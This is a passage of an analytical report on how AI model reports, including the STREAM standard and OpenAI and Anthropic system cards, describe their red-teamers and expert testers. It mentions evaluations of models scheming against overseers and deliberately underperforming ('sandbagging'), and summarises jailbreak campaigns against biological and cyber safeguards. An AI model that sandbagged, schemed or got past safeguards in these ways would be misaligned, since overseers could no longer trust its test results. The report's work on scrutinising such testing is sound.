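The most detailed published rules for describing the people involved in testing an AI model do not apply to red-teamers. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a voluntary standard for what a model report, their general term for a system card or model card, should include about its evaluations. They come from research organisations including SecureBio and METR, which also evaluates AI models, and they consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report scores 1 point for each one it satisfies, 0.5 for each one where it meets only a stated minimum, and 0 for the rest.

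STREAM requires the information to appear in the model report itself. Developers get no credit for details that appear only in a benchmark's original paper, because readers should have the evidence in one place. Unlike most of the guidance, STREAM covers only what developers publish.

STREAM's first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. Some require long written answers, which experts may have to grade, and many compare the model with a human baseline. STREAM therefore contains rules about three groups of people.

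At minimum, a report must give the graders' specific qualifications, such as a doctorate in microbiology, and any institutional affiliations. For full credit, it must also give the number of graders and briefly explain how the developer recruited them. The report should mention any training the graders received.

For the people who set the human baseline, a report must at least state how many took part and their qualifications, including their fields and their education or professional experience. For full credit, it must also describe how they were recruited. If recruitment was likely to bias the sample, for instance because all the experts came from one research group, the report must disclose that.

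Unless a test is an unmodified public benchmark, the report must describe the qualifications and affiliation of whoever wrote its answer key or grading rubric. If the developer created the test with an outside organisation, the report must state what the developer did.

McCaslin and colleagues' reasons for these rules would apply equally to red-teamers. Having few graders makes scores less reliable, and "expert" can be interpreted so broadly that a comparison with experts means little unless the report explains who they were.

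Complying would not take much space. In the model answer on graders, a fictional developer recruits five people with doctorates in microbiology through a named network of experts, gives them two hours' training, pays them and reports that they have no continuing conflicts of interest. The description takes three sentences and identifies nobody. STREAM explicitly allows developers to omit details that would identify individual graders. If other information is too sensitive to publish, a developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

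McCaslin and colleagues left red-teaming out of STREAM because red-teaming methods differ from those of benchmarks and need further reporting rules. They expect many of STREAM's criteria to matter for red-teaming too, but warn that meeting them would not be enough. If STREAM's standard for graders were applied to red-teamers, the Astra card's account of OpenAI's four unnamed red-teaming organisations would get no credit, because it gives neither the testers' qualifications nor their affiliations.

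The standard covers red-teamers indirectly. If testers tried to get around a model's safeguards during a benchmark, full credit requires a short account of how rigorous the attempts were, for example in hours spent. In the accompanying sample answer, an internal red team spends six weeks, or 240 person-hours, developing its techniques. Another sample answer mentions 120 person-hours of work by external red-team specialists. Neither includes the size of the red team or its members' expertise. The same document's sample description of a human baseline, however, breaks down 15 experts by discipline, years of experience and type of laboratory work. A developer that copied these examples would disclose much more about the people who took a test for comparison than about its red-teamers.

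#### Three reports marked against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently marked most of the evaluations, all three authors then settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. The reports came out before STREAM, so their developers could not have followed its criteria. Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were among the more detailed reports available.

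Of the 23 criteria that apply to individual evaluations, they found 16 that at least one report met at least in part, and seven that no report met even partly, including the one for providing an example question. Any single evaluation usually met far fewer than 16. On one laboratory-protocol test, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part. The Gemini report never met more than 5 of 19.

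The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. Compared only with earlier models, the same scores had looked like routine progress between versions. Reed and colleagues point out that the comparison with experts is flawed because the experts answered a harder version of a virology test than the model did. The experts' score alone would not show this, so STREAM calls for developers to report differences between the two tests as well as describe the people who took the human version.

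Reed and colleagues also left out red-teaming, so their marks don't show how well the three reports described their red-teamers. A report could get full marks without identifying its red-teamers or giving their number or professions.

Evaluators can also publish their own reports. SecureBio follows assessment principles that build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and says it has released reports on pre-release tests independently of the developers, for example on GPT-5.5. Such reports may include details about an evaluation that the developer's card omits. However, the evaluators that follow such principles are already willing to be named, and the principles place no duty on developers that hire anonymous contractors.

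### Legal duties, and how the texts compare

The binding rules require developers to publish little about their testers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but it need not give the evaluators' number, qualifications or terms of engagement. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. It goes further than SB 53 on qualifications, calling for evaluation teams that combine technical knowledge of AI with expertise in the risk concerned. It also calls for qualified,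 independent external evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer searches for evaluators and cannot find any. A safety framework outline from METR (2025) that links to the Code has headings for both "qualified model evaluation teams" and "independent external assessors". Signatories send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public is entitled at most to a summary.

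In the table, "no" means the text does not explicitly ask for the fact. Under STREAM, the row on red-teamers refers to people who attack a model in a separate red-teaming exercise.

| Text and request | Number | Expertise | Affiliation and independence | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. AI Safety Institute, AI 800-1: assemble | No | Domain expertise and varied perspectives | Independence from the developer; no conflicting incentives | Choose people able to do the task |
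| AI 800-1: record, and share within the supply chain | Only if "composition" includes it | Yes | Only if "composition" includes it | Only if "composition" includes it |
| AI 800-1: publish a transparency report | No | No | No | No |
| Feffer and colleagues, question bank: assemble | Internal and external members | Yes | Internal or external; incentives | Criteria for inclusion |
| Feffer and colleagues, minimum for a report | No | Only if it counts as a resource | No | No |
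| McCaslin and colleagues, STREAM: publish, graders | For full credit | Yes | Institutional affiliation | For full credit |
| STREAM: publish, human baseline | Yes | Yes | Only where it may bias the sample | For full credit |
| STREAM: publish, red-teamers | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| SB 53: publish | No | No | Extent of third-party involvement | No |
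| EU Code of Practice: assemble, and report to the AI Office | No | Yes | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | Evaluators must be suitably qualified |

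## What have OpenAI's GPT system cards said about their testers?

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers for its major releases since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2, according to Ahmad and colleagues. How much it has disclosed about them has varied widely. The fullest account of individual testers is in the August 2024 card for GPT-4o. The 2026 cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra contain much more about outside organisations than about the people who tried to break the models' safeguards.

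### GPT-4: more than 50 experts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the model's system card, says the company engaged "over 50 experts" to attack the model. Their fields included the long-term risks of AI, cybersecurity, biological risk and international security.

The Frontier Model Forum, in a paper to which OpenAI contributed, put the number of these same testers at 41, at least ten fewer than OpenAI's figure. Some experts may have joined late, or the larger figure may include people who advised on risks without attacking the model.

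In a footnote to the card, OpenAI says it uses "red teamer", "for simplicity", for everyone who did stress testing, boundary testing or red-teaming. Some of the 50 would probably not have counted as red-teamers under the narrower definition it was using by 2025.

Testers examined whether GPT-4 could help someone develop nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They chose questions, put them to both the model and ordinary search engines, and found that the model shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. OpenAI says the red team assessed what the model could do but did not estimate how likely anyone was to use it for this purpose.

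In any system card, readers most need to know about the testers when the testers found nothing, as two of the findings here show. Red-teamers found that the model could identify companies more likely to violate US export restrictions. It hardly matters who they were, because anyone with access to the same model could try to reproduce the answer. They also found that they could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. That result is fairly reassuring if several experienced chemists spent weeks trying, but it means almost nothing if one political scientist spent an afternoon. OpenAI does not report how many people tried or what training they had.

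OpenAI describes preliminary results in which the model, when asked, wrote text favourable to autocratic governments in multiple languages. It calls for more testing of whether the choice of language makes a difference. Someone had to read those answers and recognise the slant, but the passage does not give the languages or the number of people who spoke them.

The public record on recruitment is better for GPT-4 than for most later models. OpenAI's criteria for choosing the experts are public, and it acknowledges in the system card that its selection of red-teamers introduced some bias. That acknowledgement at least partly answers a planning question that Feffer and colleagues later proposed about a team's blind spots, perhaps the hardest of their questions for a developer to answer in public. The GPT-4 report also credits OpenAI staff by role. It lists Lama Ahmad as leading the expert red-teaming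 programme, and she was later first author on OpenAI's white paper on the subject.

These disclosures revealed little of commercial value. In the same report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. It evidently did not think those concerns applied to the number and fields of its testers.

### GPT-4o: four phases and 97 names

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers a model that takes in speech, text, images and video and can answer aloud. OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had "geographic backgrounds" in 29 countries. They tested successive versions of the model in four phases from early March to late June 2024.

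| Phase | Testers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development, one exchange at a time |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safety measures, in single exchanges and longer conversations; images added |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions with improved safety measures, in longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates in the iPhone app, in real-time conversations with audio and video |

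The breakdown by phase is useful because, as with Microsoft's two rounds on GPT-4, what readers can conclude from a finding depends on the phase it came from. The ten people in the first phase tested a model with few protections, while the last 65 used the app much as a customer would. A total of "more than 100" would not show that at most 65 of them tested any one version of the model.

The phases add up to 170 places. Some people probably took part in more than one phase, since OpenAI would presumably have reported 170 testers if no one had. If there were more than 100 testers in all, fewer than 70 of the places went to people who were returning. OpenAI does not report how many people returned or how many hours anyone worked. The card is much more detailed than most, but it can't be used to calculate an effective number of testers, because that requires each person's share of the attacks.

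#### Fields and languages

A footnote lists 26 fields of expertise, from chemistry, law and child safety to anthropology, biometrics and steganography (hiding messages inside other material). OpenAI discloses that the testers reported these fields themselves, so someone who once took an economics course might have claimed expertise in economics. The list does not show how many of the more than 100 testers worked in each field, so some fields could have had dozens of testers and others only one.

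Testers' languages mattered more for this model than for GPT-4 because it could speak. Red-teamers noticed that it sometimes used a non-native accent when speaking a language other than English, which a tester who did not know the language well would have missed. The figure of 45 languages therefore gives readers reason to think that the testing could have caught such problems in many languages. The figure would be more informative if OpenAI had listed the languages or given the number of testers who spoke each one, since a few polyglots could account for many of the 45.

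According to the card, the testers' data prompted several of its quantitative evaluations, and OpenAI reused some of the data to check how well safety measures held up across different voices. The card also quotes one tester who found that the model could follow research-level quantum physics and thought it would make "a more intelligent brainstorming partner".

#### Names without employers

At the end of the card, OpenAI thanks 97 red-teamers by name, slightly fewer than the "more than 100" in the text, perhaps because some preferred not to be named. One is listed with only an initial for a surname. OpenAI notes that taking part does not mean endorsing its policies or its plans for releasing the model.

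The card does not list these people's employers or match them to the 26 fields. A reader could identify many of the academics by searching for their names, but would still have to guess which of them had tested the model on chemistry. For graders, the STREAM standard calls for almost the reverse, qualifications and affiliations without names. STREAM's approach is better for judging the quality of the tests, but names let a journalist or researcher contact the people and ask what happened.

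The GPT-4o card's section on external red-teaming does not explain how OpenAI found these testers or whether it paid them. It also has no remark on selection bias like the one in the GPT-4 card. The GPT-4o card therefore discloses less about recruitment than the GPT-4 card, but more about the number of testers, their languages and the phases of testing.

Below the individuals, the acknowledgements list three "red teaming organizations": METR, Apollo Research and Virtue AI. The card's section on third-party assessments describes the work of the first two. METR had the model attempt 86 long tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity and compared its performance with that of people given various amounts of time. Apollo Research used 14 tasks to test whether the model could reason about itself and others well enough to scheme against its overseers. Neither assessment looked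 much like red-teaming. Both organizations worked on GPT-4o after OpenAI had released the version that answered only in text, so their assessments could still have affected the launch of the voice features but not that first release.

The card also mentions several other groups who should not be added to the total. The largest, more than 3,800 people in the United States, took part in a study of whether the model's voice could change their political preferences, and did not try to make the model misbehave. To see how much the model helped with biological questions, OpenAI had experts and novices answer them using either the internet or a version of the model. The card also credits ten more people for a separate set of evaluations called Uhura.

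### OpenAI's own advice on choosing testers

Three months after the GPT-4o card, Ahmad and colleagues described in the white paper how OpenAI assembles a group of testers. Internal teams usually decide first which subjects to test, because they know the early test results and where the model is likely to have improved. They consider known weak points in OpenAI's policies and how people are expected to use the product. Ideally, each subject comes with a hypothesis about who might cause what harm to whom. OpenAI then looks for people to test these subjects.

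The outsiders may narrow or widen the list once they start work. This only partly remedies the bias OpenAI acknowledged with GPT-4. A lawyer on the team may well point out a legal risk OpenAI had missed, but there may be no lawyer on the team if OpenAI didn't think of law in the first place.

The white paper adds academic groups to the usual sources of outside testers, such as invited experts, commercial firms and public contests. An individual physician may have clinical knowledge but not know how to get past a model's refusals, while a commercial red-teaming firm may know how to do that but lack clinical knowledge. If a card does not identify the source of its testers, readers cannot tell which of the two did the testing.

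Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for external red-teaming: finding new risks, testing safeguards, adding specialist knowledge and providing an independent assessment. The last is supposed to strengthen trust by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. OpenAI cannot reduce a perceived conflict of interest if the public knows nothing about the testers, though it can still benefit from their specialist knowledge.

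OpenAI could say more about its testers without gathering much new information. According to the white paper, it instructs each red-teamer to document findings, usually in a set format. An entry typically includes the prompt, the model's answer, the type of problem, a severity rating, and notes on how the tester arrived at the rating. OpenAI then reviews the findings to decide which examples break its policies and whether it needs new policies. It should therefore be able to count its testers and the findings of each. The paper also recommends fair pay, informed consent and mental health support, because the work exposes people to disturbing material and requires them to think like attackers. An organiser that follows this advice will have records of whom it paid and how much.

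The GPT-4o card compares well with the white paper's suggestions. The paper suggests six characteristics on which a team may vary, and the card covers three of them by giving the testers' fields, countries and languages. The card also discloses everything on the paper's list of things a developer might disclose, including examples of what the testers found. Neither list includes the number of testers, their hours or their pay, so OpenAI did more than its own white paper proposed when it gave a headcount for each phase.

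#### o1 and the models of 2025

The white paper also briefly discusses o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Scientists helped evaluate how well the o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments and how the models handled laboratory safety. Ahmad and colleagues use this as their example of what specialists add. They give the testers' profession and task, but not their number or their branches of science.

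In 2025, OpenAI's panels of biology experts for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 did much the same kind of work as the weapons specialists did on GPT-4, but OpenAI no longer counted it as red-teaming. Counts of its red-teamers could therefore fall between 2023 and 2025 even if OpenAI used just as many experts.

### GPT-5.5: named organisations and unnamed experts

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published on April 23, 2026, names five outside evaluators. SecureBio and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tested the model's knowledge of biology. CAISI, Irregular and UK AISI tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for signs of deception and sabotage, including "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test.

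The card describes in some detail the terms on which the testers worked. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from April 2 to April 9, with the filters for dangerous biological content turned off. It ran its own tests and also questioned the model by hand in open-ended conversations. CAISI and UK AISI each received a version close to the one OpenAI planned to launch and another that refused less often. The card also reports limitations of the testing, such as UK AISI's view that the model would have scored higher with a larger computing allowance.

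The card does not describe the people inside these organisations. CAISI used "SMEs", or subject-matter experts, to probe the model's cyber abilities, and worked with unspecified partners in the US government on biology. The card gives no headcount for them or for the staff of the other four evaluators. This is less serious than it would be for anonymous contractors, because a reader can look up SecureBio, for example, and judge its competence from its reports. But an organisation's reputation is only a rough guide to the quality of a particular assessment, because either a senior scientist or new recruits may have done the work.

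#### Counted for the exam, uncounted for the attack

The same card describes other people precisely. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 108 questions about laboratory protocols with serious errors deliberately introduced. For comparison, 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience answered the same questions. Another test, TroubleshootingBench, uses 52 unpublished protocols with three questions each. Scientists with doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out protocols they had used themselves, and independent experts reviewed the questions. Twelve other experts with doctorates took the test as the human baseline.

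These descriptions are short and identify nobody, but they affect how a reader should interpret the results. OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert's score on TroubleshootingBench, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold for the model. Because OpenAI reports that only 12 people took the test, readers can see that this score depends on the best two or three of them, and that a different dozen might have set the threshold noticeably higher or lower.

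The section on testing the biological safeguards is much vaguer. The tests were meant to find out whether "expert red-teamers" could get past the protections against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied some of the prompts and marking criteria, while other campaigns used criteria that experts had developed. Persistent attacks got harmful answers from the model itself, but a separate classifier identified the serious ones. In the final version, the safeguards as a whole blocked every high-severity jailbreak that the campaigns had found and OpenAI had verified.

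The section does not give the number of testers, their fields, their employers or the time they spent. The word "expert" is ambiguous. It could refer to biologists, who can tell whether an answer would work in a laboratory, or to people skilled at jailbreaking, who may know no biology. OpenAI's phrase "sustained expert jailbreaking" suggests skilled jailbreakers, while the "expert-developed" marking criteria suggest that biologists were also involved. The section also does not state that the testers were external, and its description would fit OpenAI's own staff equally well.

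The corresponding section on cybersecurity does have "external" in its heading, but it too refers to "expert red-teamers" without giving their number, employers or total hours. OpenAI does not explain in either section why it gives so little detail. It might worry about exposing people who know how to extract dangerous information, or its contracts might require confidentiality. Those would be good reasons to withhold names and perhaps employers, but hardly to leave out a sentence like "eight virologists and six professional red-teamers worked for three weeks".

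For the jailbreaks to be "verified", someone had to judge whether each one was real and whether the answer was dangerous enough to count as high-severity. The claim that the safeguards blocked everything depends on those judgements, since a stricter judge would have put more jailbreaks on the list. The STAR study found that ratings can vary with who the judges are. OpenAI does not describe the judges here either.

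#### Where the unnamed testers matter most

The anonymity of these testers may matter more in biology, where the named organisations did not test the same things. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could jailbreak the model, and the card records its uncertainty on that point. CAISI's biological work concerned the help the model might give experts. OpenAI also opened a bug bounty, by invitation and application, for researchers who could find a single jailbreak that worked across a set of biological challenges, but the card reports no results from it. The reader therefore has to rely mainly on the unnamed experts for evidence that the biological safeguards would withstand a skilled attacker.

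For cybersecurity, the card names an organisation that attacked the safeguards. UK AISI found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, and developing it took six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify that the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. The card also reports that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from the external campaigns.

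On both subjects, the most reassuring evidence about the finished safeguards comes from the testers about whom OpenAI discloses least. The evidence could still be sound, since these unnamed testers may have been excellent and may have worked for months. But their result is negative, like the failure of GPT-4's testers to obtain new biochemical substances, so its strength depends on their ability and effort. It may also be narrower than it first appears. Safeguards that block every jailbreak found in a campaign could still fail against a new attempt by the same people, and the card does not make clear whether the testers tried again on the final version.

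The six hours UK AISI needed to break an earlier version of the safeguards are the only measure of human effort in any of these passages, and they give some idea of the skill and time required. Without a comparable figure for the unnamed campaigns, readers can't tell whether those testers tried as hard. The final result would be quite impressive if they spent 600 hours, but much less so if they spent only six, since that was enough to break the earlier version.

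The GPT-5.5 system card also mentions two groups that are easy to mistake for testers. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave OpenAI feedback on real uses of the model before its release, but OpenAI does not describe them as attacking it. Advisers from OpenAI's Cyber Frontier Risk Council considered where the safeguards might get in the way of legitimate security work, which is close to the opposite of red-teaming.

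### GPT-6 Astra: organisations, and machines with names

The Astra card, from September 2026, continues this trend by naming OpenAI's outside evaluators but not the four private organisations that looked for jailbreaks. It does give some information about recruitment by disclosing that the four have longstanding relationships with OpenAI, while the GPT-5.5 card gives none for its expert red-teamers. A long relationship suggests competence, since OpenAI would probably not keep rehiring a firm that found nothing, but it also suggests some dependence on OpenAI's business.

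For the card's chapter on robustness, which covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, OpenAI relied heavily on automated attackers. One set of tests used prompts that attacker models, one of which OpenAI names as GPT-Red, had written to defeat earlier versions of GPT. A second set used attackers that OpenAI derived from internal red-teaming exercises and that could adapt over several turns of conversation. The card for GPT-5.5 had a similar test, also based on red-teaming exercises. In a post on its preparations for Astra, OpenAI credits "intensive automated red-teaming" with finding jailbreaks that it used to improve the safeguards of GPT-5.6, the model between GPT-5.5 and Astra.

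OpenAI says that half of the fixed jailbreak prompts came from an automated attacker that had played no part in producing Astra's training data. This matters because a model may learn to resist the attacker it trained against but remain vulnerable to others. Using a separate attacker is roughly comparable to using an independent human tester. OpenAI does not say whether earlier attacks by the four private organisations went into Astra's training, so it is unclear whether they were testing the model on tricks it had already seen.

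Automation also makes it harder to trace whose ideas a test is based on. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turns the prompts of human red-teamers into evaluations that it can easily repeat on later models. For GPT-4, a tester's discovery that the model could encrypt and decrypt text led to further tests of that ability. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used red-teamers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 generate many more. If none of the red-teamers thought about, say, fraud against elderly users, thousands of generated variations on their prompts may not cover it either. The GPT-4o card gives some idea of who the red-teamers were, but the chapter on robustness doesn't describe who took part in the "internal red-teaming exercises" behind Astra's adaptive attackers.

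People still supply some of the test requests directly. In its public summary of Astra's safety, OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests drawn from real use and from "adversarial human red-teaming". The summary does not identify the red-teamers, who might be employees, contractors or people from the four private organisations. The requests might date from this release or an earlier one.

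### The campaigns compared

The table gives the four facts for the main campaigns in which people attacked OpenAI's GPT models or tested them for dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum is the source for how OpenAI recruited GPT-4's experts and for the lower count of those experts.

| Campaign | Number | Expertise | Affiliation | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023), expert testing | Over 50, or 41 | AI risk, cybersecurity, biological risk, international security and others | Researchers and industry professionals | Prior research or experience in chosen risk areas |
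| GPT-4o (2024), external red-teaming | More than 100, with a figure for each phase | 26 self-reported fields; 45 languages | 97 names without employers | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 (2026), biological safeguards | Not given | "Expert" | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.5, external cyber campaigns | Not given | "Expert" | External, otherwise not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.5, UK AISI's test of cyber safeguards | Not given, but six hours for one attack | "Expert" | UK government institute | Not given |
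| GPT-6 Astra (2026), private jailbreak testing | Four organisations | Human skill combined with automated methods | Private organisations, unnamed | Longstanding relationships |

The campaigns in the second and third rows had different aims, so the difference between the rows should not be read as a steady decline in testing. GPT-4o was a new kind of product, and OpenAI wanted people from many countries and professions to discover what might go wrong when a model could speak. In the GPT-5.5 campaigns, OpenAI tested whether particular safeguards would stop a few very serious kinds of misuse. A dozen specialists might do that better than a hundred people who speak 45 languages between them. The 2026 card doesn't give the number of testers, but a smaller number would not have been a sign of worse testing.

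The two cards also don't show when OpenAI's practice changed, or whether it changed for every kind of campaign. OpenAI released several models between August 2024 and April 2026, and it was still bringing in specialists for expert panels in 2025. Over the whole period, the cards also added separate sections on named evaluators' findings and reservations, which the GPT-4 report did not have. The account of UK AISI's successful attack on GPT-5.5 is more useful to readers than a longer list of names in the acknowledgements would have been.

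OpenAI found room to describe the 19 scientists and 12 experts who took its biology tests, and it did so without identifying them. Neither lack of space nor the need for anonymity therefore explains why the GPT-5.5 card omits similar details about the people who tested its safeguards. Those details would have added perhaps two sentences.

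## What have Anthropic's Claude documents said about their testers?

Anthropic described a group of testers most fully in a research paper about one of its safeguards, where it reported how many people applied, how it chose among them and roughly how long they worked. Its system cards are less complete. In a June 2026 card, for example, it gave the number and qualifications of the people in three biology and chemistry exercises, but in the same chapter it cited the opinions of expert red-teamers without saying how many there were.

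### From crowdworkers to contracted specialists

Anthropic's early red-teaming research relied on crowdworkers, including the 324 people in the study by Ganguli and colleagues. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, which Anthropic published in July 2023, concerns risks to national security, which few crowdworkers could have judged. Five days earlier, the company had joined commitments announced at the White House that included internal and external security testing.

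Anthropic's specialist testers were harder to identify than its crowdworkers. *Red teaming and model evaluations*, an account of the company's testing policy, reports that Anthropic has "contracted with a third party" to look for misuse that might affect national security. The phrase does not identify the firm, the number of testers or their expertise.

Anthropic still uses crowdworkers. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says it engages them through "data work platforms" for several tasks, including adversarial testing. It works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay, and its procurement contracts set standards for the workers' wellness. The passage does not name the platforms or give the number of workers, their countries or their rates of pay. Ganguli and colleagues published all of these details for the 2022 crowdworkers, so Anthropic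 now discloses much less about this group.

### Biologists and chemists

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small number of vetted partners. Before releasing either, it had to decide whether the model reached two thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones.

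Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Much of the evidence for and against that judgment came from people who had worked with the model, so how far to trust the judgment depends partly on their backgrounds. The table shows what Anthropic discloses about them in its chapter on these risks.

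| Exercise | Number | Expertise | Affiliation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming, biology | Not given | Biological defence specialists | Internal, and Deloitte | Not given |
| Expert red-teaming, chemistry | Not given | "Domain experts" | Internal and external | Not given |
| Uplift trial, biology | 15, in five teams | In each team, a biologist with a doctorate, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models | Not given | Not given |
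| Uplift trial, chemistry | 10, working alone | Doctorates in chemistry | Not given | Not given |
| Tabletop exercise on a crop disease | 12, in six pairs | In each pair, a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in language models | Frontier Design named; employers not given | 16 hours |

An uplift trial is meant to measure how much a model helps people with a task they might otherwise struggle to do. The two trials and the tabletop exercise had 37 places in total, and Anthropic gives a doctoral level and field for 21 of them. It does not explain how it, or anyone acting for it, found these people. Deloitte, which is named in the chapter, may have found some of them, but it is unclear from the chapter whether the firm's specialists were its own staff or people it had hired for the job.

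Little or none of this would count as red-teaming by OpenAI's definition. The expert panels and uplift trials used an early helpful-only version of the model, which had no safeguards to get past. The tabletop exercise, which Anthropic calls "beneficial red teaming", was even less like an attack. Its 12 participants designed ways to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus and never tried to make the model misbehave, so including them in a total of red-teamers would inflate it.

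#### Two experts out of how many?

The missing headcount matters most in the expert panels. Anthropic reports that two biology experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better, and that "several reviewers" credited it with design help that few people could provide. Two would be a majority of a panel of three biologists, but on a panel of 20, the other 18 may have thought less of the model. Anthropic describes the testers as "internal and external panels of domain experts" and doesn't give their number anywhere in the chapter.

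Some of these experts had tested earlier Claude models, since they noted that citations had become more accurate. The Deloitte panel also compared the model with its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Returning testers make comparisons between models more trustworthy, because different ratings are less likely to come from having different raters. But they may also miss the same problems again. Anthropic does not report how many testers returned.

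The chapter gives more detail about who judged the results. The expert red-teamers graded the feasibility of their own scenarios, while outside experts independently graded the work from the uplift trials. People who have spent hours guiding a model towards a plan may well be poor judges of whether it would work, so the independent grades deserve more weight. But the chapter also omits the number and qualifications of the independent graders, both of which a report needs to earn full credit for its graders under the STREAM standard.

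#### What the headcounts reveal

When Anthropic gives numbers, readers can use them to question its conclusions. In the tabletop exercise, three pairs included a plant pathology specialist, and three others included a general microbiologist. Two of these specialists were world-leading experts in the subject. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge", and calls the result the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single evaluation.

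With only three pairs on each side, one unusually able participant could have changed the ranking. That person could have been a biologist or one of the six language-model experts, one in each pair, whose qualifications the card doesn't describe. Every pair could also use Claude, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it, although that is a reasonable guess. Anthropic's graders estimated that the pairs' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, but this too is a judgment by experts whose number the card doesn't give.

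The chemistry trial compared seven chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet. If the model made no difference and no scores tied, there would be a 1 in 120 chance that all seven model users outscored all three others. That result would be fairly strong evidence that the model helped, while a mixed order would be weak evidence. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the comparison group but not the individual scores, so readers can't tell whether the scores separated this cleanly.

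The biology trial is harder to interpret. Anthropic describes no teams working without the model, and the uplift it reports is what the participants perceived. All five teams settled on the same class of agent. They may have done so because of the model's advice or because Anthropic had built the teams to the same pattern, and more varied teams would have helped to separate the two explanations.

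#### Experts who are also non-experts

The card uses the word "expert" in at least two senses. Anthropic lists the participants in the chemistry trial as chemists with doctorates, but in reporting the results it appears to call the same trial the "non-expert PhD exercise". It calls the people who had only the internet a "non-expert control group". It also calls the five biology teams "non-expert teams", although each had a biologist with a doctorate.

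Anthropic presumably means that these people knew their science but not weapons. The distinction is sensible, because a chemist who develops medicines has no reason to know how to make a nerve agent. But readers learn little from the word "expert" alone, since someone with a given doctorate could be an expert in one card and a non-expert in another, or even both within one chapter. Here, readers can use the degrees and fields to work out what Anthropic meant, but they have no such check for the expert panels.

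As in OpenAI's cards, some of the people described most carefully took a test so that their results could be compared with the model's. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied a task in which a model predicts the properties of RNA sequences and designs new ones. Anthropic reports that 57 people had attempted it since 2018, that Dyno drew them from "the leading edge of the US ML-bio labor market", and that their instructions allowed them two to three hours at most. Two days after the card came out, Anthropic revised it to credit the Center for AI Safety for its part in a virology test.

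### Did the biology sections become more detailed?

Anthropic has regularly included expert red-teaming in its biology testing since at least May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. For those models, it reported the red-teaming alongside trials of whether the model helped people acquire biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help, and released it under stricter safeguards called ASL-3.

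The table of contents in the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists separate sections on "expert red teaming" and on red-teaming with CAISI, the US government's testing body. Anthropic kept both sections in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. The headings identify the first group of testers only by skill and the second only by employer.

The biology sections for Mythos Preview again include "expert red teaming", but none has CAISI in its heading. For Mythos 5, a single section covers all the human exercises, and the outside organizations named in it are Deloitte and Frontier Design. Private firms have thus replaced a public institution as the named outsiders in the biology chapters. CAISI may still have been testing Claude models, since a government body might not want such work described in a public document.

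The cards seem to have become less detailed about the size of the expert panel. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, at least 12 experts took part in its red-teaming, and their median rating for the model's help was 2 out of 4. If that is accurate, the earlier card showed readers roughly how many opinions lay behind the median. The Mythos 5 card gives no such figure for its panels, although it does give one for each trial. The change is therefore not all in one direction, and counting the names or numbers in the whole chapter would hide it.

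#### Models with no expert testers

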